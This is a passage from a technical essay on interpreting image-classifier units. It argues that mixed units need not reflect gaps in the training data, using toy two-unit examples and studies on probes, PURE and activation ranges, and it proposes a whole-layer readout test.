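The four datasets would also help show whether support or frequency matters more. Dorrell and colleagues' linear model favours separate units when exceptions make up 1 per cent or more of the data, while the simplest model from Mencattini and colleagues favours a merged feature until exceptions reach 50 per cent. A classifier may not behave like either model, but a sharp change at 1 per cent would suggest that support matters more, and a gradual change would suggest that frequency does.

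Researchers should also retrain some networks on the unchanged data from new initial weights. A unit chosen because it looks especially mixed will often have a less mixed counterpart in the next network, even when the data is the same. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the new images. Tests of statistical significance should compare whole networks, because units in the same network influence one another.

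Retraining from scratch tests whether better data would have prevented the mixture, but it can't show what happens to a particular unit. To find out, researchers could continue training one group of finished networks on the 10 or 50 per cent dataset and a second group on the original data for equally long, measuring the same units at intervals. If a mixed unit lost its response to grass only in the first group, and another unit gained one, that would be the first direct evidence of a split.

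## When concepts are spread over many units

Attributing mixed units to the training data assumes that a network will learn separate units for two concepts if they appear separately in its training images. But a concept can be distributed, meaning that it is represented by the joint activity of many units rather than by any single one. When concepts are distributed, a mixed unit is little evidence about the training data.

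### Two concepts on two units

Take a layer with two units and two concepts, A and B, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The layer represents A along the direction (1, 1) and B along (1, −1). Before any ReLU, the activations are:

unit 1 = A + B

unit 2 = A − B

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 |

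Unit 1 responds equally to A and B, so it looks polysemantic. Yet the two directions are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the next layer can recover both concepts exactly:

A = (unit 1 + unit 2) ÷ 2

B = (unit 1 − unit 2) ÷ 2

The layer has as many units as concepts and isn't in superposition. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to show that a unit can respond to several concepts even when no feature directions overlap.

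If each row of the table accounts for a quarter of the training images, A and B are independent and the dataset passes a coverage test. More images would only repeat the four rows. Separate labels for A and B wouldn't help, because the last layer can already predict both. So adding data won't necessarily change unit 1.

Solinsky and Pakhomov describe how, in networks without activation functions, later weights can undo a change of directions. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) makes the same point about rotations. The output stays the same for every input, including images that nobody has collected. Weight decay penalizes the original and rotated networks equally, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged.

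Like Zhou and Klindt's analysis, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) guarantees that a classifier recovers the factors behind its data only up to a linear transformation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) found in experiments that learned representations agreed more closely as models and datasets grew, but still only up to a linear transformation.

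### Why the unit axes are not arbitrary

Real networks have activation functions. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its input changes its output.

In the example, rectification turns unit 2's −1 into 0. The next layer can still classify all four cases: A is present when the two activations add up to more than 1.5, and B is present when unit 1 exceeds unit 2 by more than 0.5. But no weighted sum of the activations gives the exact values of A and B. Preserving those values requires adding a constant of 1 to unit 2, which makes it active even on images with neither concept. A penalty on activity therefore favours a separate unit for each concept here, as in Dorrell and colleagues' model when every combination occurs.

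*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the unit axes of such a layer a privileged basis, which makes concepts more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the activation function causes the alignment. He trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and small photographs, using activation functions that act along directions other than the unit axes. One layer had 24 units and 48 such directions. For each pair of these directions, he swept a cone through the plane containing them and counted the activation vectors inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions rather than the unit axes. No activation function came directly before the layer he examined, so the clustering had to come from the learned weights.

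This is good evidence about the cause in small autoencoders. As Bird acknowledges, it doesn't establish that each direction stands for one concept, because the count covers the whole dataset regardless of what the images show.

Unit axes are also special to some extent in larger networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared ResNet-20 classifiers with different random seeds. The units of two networks matched best without rotation, and the match worsened steadily as one network's activations were rotated. Zhou and Klindt compared four ImageNet networks and found that a network's more interpretable units tended to have closer counterparts in the other three. Neither result rules out mixed units, since two networks could learn the same mixture.

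Zhou and Klindt used simulations to show more precisely when the reply holds. They trained networks with and without a ReLU on artificial data in which the concept values were either sparse and nonnegative or points on a sphere. Every network recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation, but only networks with a ReLU trained on sparse, nonnegative values gave each concept its own unit. Weight decay sped up this alignment, and allowing negative concept values made it much worse.

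The data matter in these simulations because of the range of values that each concept takes, not because any combination of concepts is missing. Adding examples of cows on sand wouldn't change that range.

In trained image classifiers, the alignment is only partial. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, learned new directions from the activations of two ImageNet classifiers and scored how closely each direction follows a single unit:

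alignment = (√p − L₁/L₂) ÷ (√p − 1)

Here p is the number of units in the layer, L₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's weights, and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A direction along one unit scores 1, and a direction spread evenly over the whole layer, such as (1, 1) in the example, scores 0. The average score was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over about 195 of them would score 0.40, but so could a direction with a few large weights and many small ones.

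Colin and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that ResNet-50 has more superposition. But a rotation also lowers the score, even when a layer has more units than it needs, so the score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

The reply therefore explains why many units have a clear meaning and why units are worth examining, but it doesn't justify inferring a gap in the data from a mixed unit.

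### Concepts carried by groups of units

In this literature, "distributed" can mean that an object is represented by a combination of independent features or that a single feature is spread over many units. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, describes the first kind of representation. A word, for instance, can have one direction for gender and another for plural. Researchers can understand this kind one feature at a time, but the second kind is harder.

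Reading several units together reduces errors, but by less than it would if the units made their errors independently. Dalal and colleagues studied three skyscraper units, 22, 54 and 63, which were all active on 95.4 per cent of the skyscraper images and 29.1 per cent of the others. With independent errors, the second figure would be about 20 per cent, so the units tend to respond to the same wrong images, probably because those images share something with skyscrapers. Unit 63 also belongs to a pair that detects buildings in general, so its meaning depends partly on which other units are active.

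### Two mistakes in reading data tests

Two mistakes are easy to make when someone uses a data-sufficiency test to explain units one at a time.

The first mistake is to blame the data for a mixed unit when the layer separates the concepts. Suppose A is "cow" and B is "grass" in the two-unit example, where the layer has a separate direction for each concept, and the training set has no images of camels on grass. An observer sees that unit 1 responds to both concepts, finds the empty cell in the coverage table, and concludes that the missing images caused the mixing. Unit 1 might have been just as mixed if the cell had been full.

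The second mistake is to trust a clean unit. Imagine a layer with these three units, where "sky" is 1 if the photograph shows blue sky:

unit 1 = cow

unit 2 = sky + grass

unit 3 = 1 + sky − grass

Unit 1 is a perfect cow detector. The last layer adds units 1 and 2, subtracts unit 3 and adds 1, so the score for "cow" comes to cow + 2 × grass. It labels a photograph "cow" if the score exceeds 1.5:

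| Photograph, without blue sky | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Cow |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Camel |
| Camel on grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Cow |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Camel |

The classifier classifies images by the ground and gets both unusual combinations wrong. Blue sky raises units 2 and 3 equally and leaves the score unchanged. The shortcut is in the difference between two units, and no unit stands for grass alone. Someone looking for a grass unit would find none and might wrongly decide that the classifier had no shortcut.

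### Concept vectors

Researchers can avoid both mistakes by looking for a concept's direction in the whole layer, as Nicolson and colleagues did for "red" and "triangle". They can estimate this direction, called a concept vector, by training a linear classifier, or probe, to separate activations for inputs with the concept from activations for inputs without it. They can also subtract the average activation for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it.

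Colin and colleagues tested whether people find learned directions easier to interpret than units. They took the 300 images that activated a unit most, factorised the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a direction and nine that didn't. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time.

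| Network | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The two sets of reference images came from the same or related classes, to stop participants from solving the task by noticing, for example, that only one set contained monkeys. Colin and colleagues think this control worked only partly. Even so, the difference is a reason to prefer directions for describing what a layer represents.

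Directions depend on data too. In the two-unit example, the difference between the average activations with and without A is:

(1, 1) + [P(B when A is present) − P(B when A is absent)] × (1, −1)

If A and B are independent, the bracket is zero and the result is exactly A's direction. If B appears in 95 per cent of the images with A and 5 per cent of those without it, the result is (1.9, 0.1), which lies almost along unit 1. A researcher who used directions instead of single units to avoid mixing A and B would get nearly the same mixture. If the concepts always appear together, the result is (2, 0) for both, much as it was for red triangles.

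Methods that don't use labelled examples also have this problem. A factorisation can separate two concepts only if their amounts vary separately in the images used, and sparse autoencoders can merge concepts that often occur together.

### Probes that rely on something else

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how serious the problem is in ResNet-50. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. For horses, the procedure went as follows:

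1. Train an ordinary horse probe.
2. Collect images without horses that this probe mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second probe to separate these mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second probe's training data contained no horses. Across all 148 concepts, such probes were right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.62. For comparison, the directions for sinks and toilets, which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

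Some of this agreement follows from the procedure. The first probe selects the images used to train the second, so the second will partly copy the first, whatever the first has learned. This would happen even if the first probe detected horses well, in which case the second would inherit some of its accuracy.

In another test, which avoids this problem, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline did best on these images, but reached only 61 per cent. Part of the drop may be due to the composites looking unnatural, but visualisations also suggested that the probes relied on backgrounds. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates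 an outdoor scene.

The probes were somewhat useful, since moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for most other classes. The direction apparently contains both the concept of a dog and things that accompany dogs.

With 100 training images and far more activation values than images, all 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training set. Many directions fit such a small set equally well, so it can't determine which is the intended one. More examples improved the ordinary probes but did little for those based on averages, because one unusual image, such as a horse on a beach, barely changes the average of 100. A probe can therefore be accurate by detecting something that often appears with the concept, just as a classifier can label cows by the grass around them.

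### Splitting a unit by its inputs

PURE, the method that Dreyer and colleagues applied to the unit for lipstick and boars, keeps the unit but divides it into several "virtual" units. It sorts images by what made the unit active. For each of the unit's top 100 images, it calculates how much every unit i in the layer below contributed:

contribution of i = activation of i × change in the unit's activation per unit change in i

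Suppose a unit adds the activations of a tube detector and a snout detector, each with a weight of 2. An image of a lipstick that activates the first by 1 gives the contributions (2, 0), and an image of a boar that activates the second by 1 gives (0, 2). The unit's activation is 2 in both cases, but the contributions differ. PURE clusters the contributions and assigns each new image to the nearest cluster.

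Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using the same CLIP distances they used to find polysemantic units. PURE separated the image crops better than clustering the layer's activations, the approach of *Disentangling Neuron Representations*. It did almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a large vision network, which they treated as the ideal. The ranking was the same with two to five clusters.

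PURE has an advantage because it ignores whatever doesn't affect the unit. For example, one ResNet unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, in photographs that may also show aeroplanes or boats. Those objects change the layer's activations but contribute little to this unit.

The method assumes that each concept reaches the unit through its own pathway. If cows and grass appear together in all of the top 100 images, both pathways are active every time and the method cannot separate the two concepts. The method can also split one concept into two. A unit that combines left-facing and right-facing dog heads has two pathways but only one meaning, and the clustering step returns as many clusters as the user requests.

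PURE also works on one unit at a time. In the two-unit example, it could divide unit 1 into a part for A and a part for B, but it wouldn't show that unit 2 carries the rest of the information about both.

### Activation ranges within one unit

A unit may also respond to different concepts with different strengths. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied this in four language models: BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. For each concept, such as business news, they recorded a unit's activations on labelled texts and calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. They then assigned the concept a range:

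μ − τσ to μ + τσ

The user sets the width by choosing τ. In one Llama unit, moderate activations corresponded to technology news, while higher ones corresponded to stories that mixed technology and business.

The ranges were tested by trying to erase one concept from a model while leaving the others intact. Intervening only within the concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than masking whole units. On Llama, the difference was up to 14 points.

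The benefit depends on how far apart the concepts' activations are. If two concepts' activations follow bell curves of equal width and τ = 1, the range for one concept includes about 2 per cent of the other's activations when the means are three standard deviations apart, and 48 per cent when they are one standard deviation apart. Haider and colleagues found some units whose concepts overlapped completely, and a lot of overlap in early layers.

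Unit 1 in the two-unit example is such a case. Its activation is 1 for A alone and 1 for B alone, so the ranges coincide although the layer separates the concepts perfectly. Gaps in the labelled texts also affect the ranges. If every text about one concept is also about another, the two will have the same range.

### Concepts that don't fit one direction

All of these methods except PURE and activation ranges represent a concept as a single direction, but some concepts aren't single directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) lists work on concepts that occupy subspaces of different sizes, form curved surfaces, or can't be separated by a straight boundary.

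The direction a dog faces is a concept that may need two dimensions. A layer could represent the angle θ with one unit for cos θ and another for sin θ. The cosine unit has the same activation, 0.5, for dogs facing 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right, so it looks like a unit for two unrelated poses. Because it is one coordinate of a circle, more pictures of dogs wouldn't turn it into a unit for one pose.

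The two-unit example also contains a nonlinear concept, "exactly one of A and B". Before the ReLU, unit 2 is 1 or −1 when this is true and 0 when it is false. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two units can separate these cases, but the absolute value of unit 2 separates them perfectly.

A failed linear probe is weak evidence that a layer lacks a concept. Shi and colleagues prove that when one number stores the difference between two independent concepts, the best linear readout explains only half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. In the same setting, a readout with a ReLU explains 99 per cent when each concept is present in 1 per cent of inputs.

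Narrow layers may make such codes more common. Zhou and Klindt proved that when a layer has fewer units than the labels require, the best representation is generally not linear in the concepts. In simulations where the labels required eight units, nonlinear networks predicted the labels better than linear ones when the layer had fewer than eight units, and about equally well when it had eight or more.

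Some information cannot be recovered by any readout. Shi and colleagues describe three concepts whose directions point 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each is easy to recover when it appears alone, but when all three are equally strong they cancel out, and the image has the same activations as one with none of them.

### The test for a whole layer

When concepts may be distributed, the useful question is whether someone can read them out of the layer separately, on examples where they come apart. For cows and grass, a researcher could proceed as follows:

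1. Collect equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, none of them from the training set.
2. Freeze the network and use part of these images to fit one readout for "cow" and another for "grass".
3. Test both readouts on the remaining images and report the accuracy for each combination.

Balance matters in the second step because a cow readout that relied on the ground instead of the cow would do well on the imaginary training set but be right on only half of the balanced set. The random backgrounds in *Probing the Probes* serve the same purpose.

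If both readouts succeed on every combination, the layer separates the concepts, and a mixed unit in that layer is not evidence that the data failed to separate them. The classifier may still use the shortcut, which is why retraining only the last layer can help. If only the cow readout works, the network may have discarded information about grass because the labels didn't require it.

If both fail, possible causes include the training data, a shortage of units, and a code that isn't linear. A slightly more flexible readout can test for a nonlinear code. Success with a very flexible readout proves little, because the readout could learn to recognise cows by itself from any layer that preserves the picture. Fitting the same readout to an untrained copy of the network gives a baseline.

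A successful readout shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. Recovering a feature's value is on the second level, and changing the network's behaviour through that feature is on the fifth. To reach the fifth level, a researcher could remove the grass direction from the activations and check whether the network still labels camels on grass as "cow".

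The layer test measures the network and a coverage table describes its training set, so neither can replace the other. If the readouts fail and the training set has no photographs of camels on grass, the next step is to add some, retrain, and repeat the test on the same held-out images.
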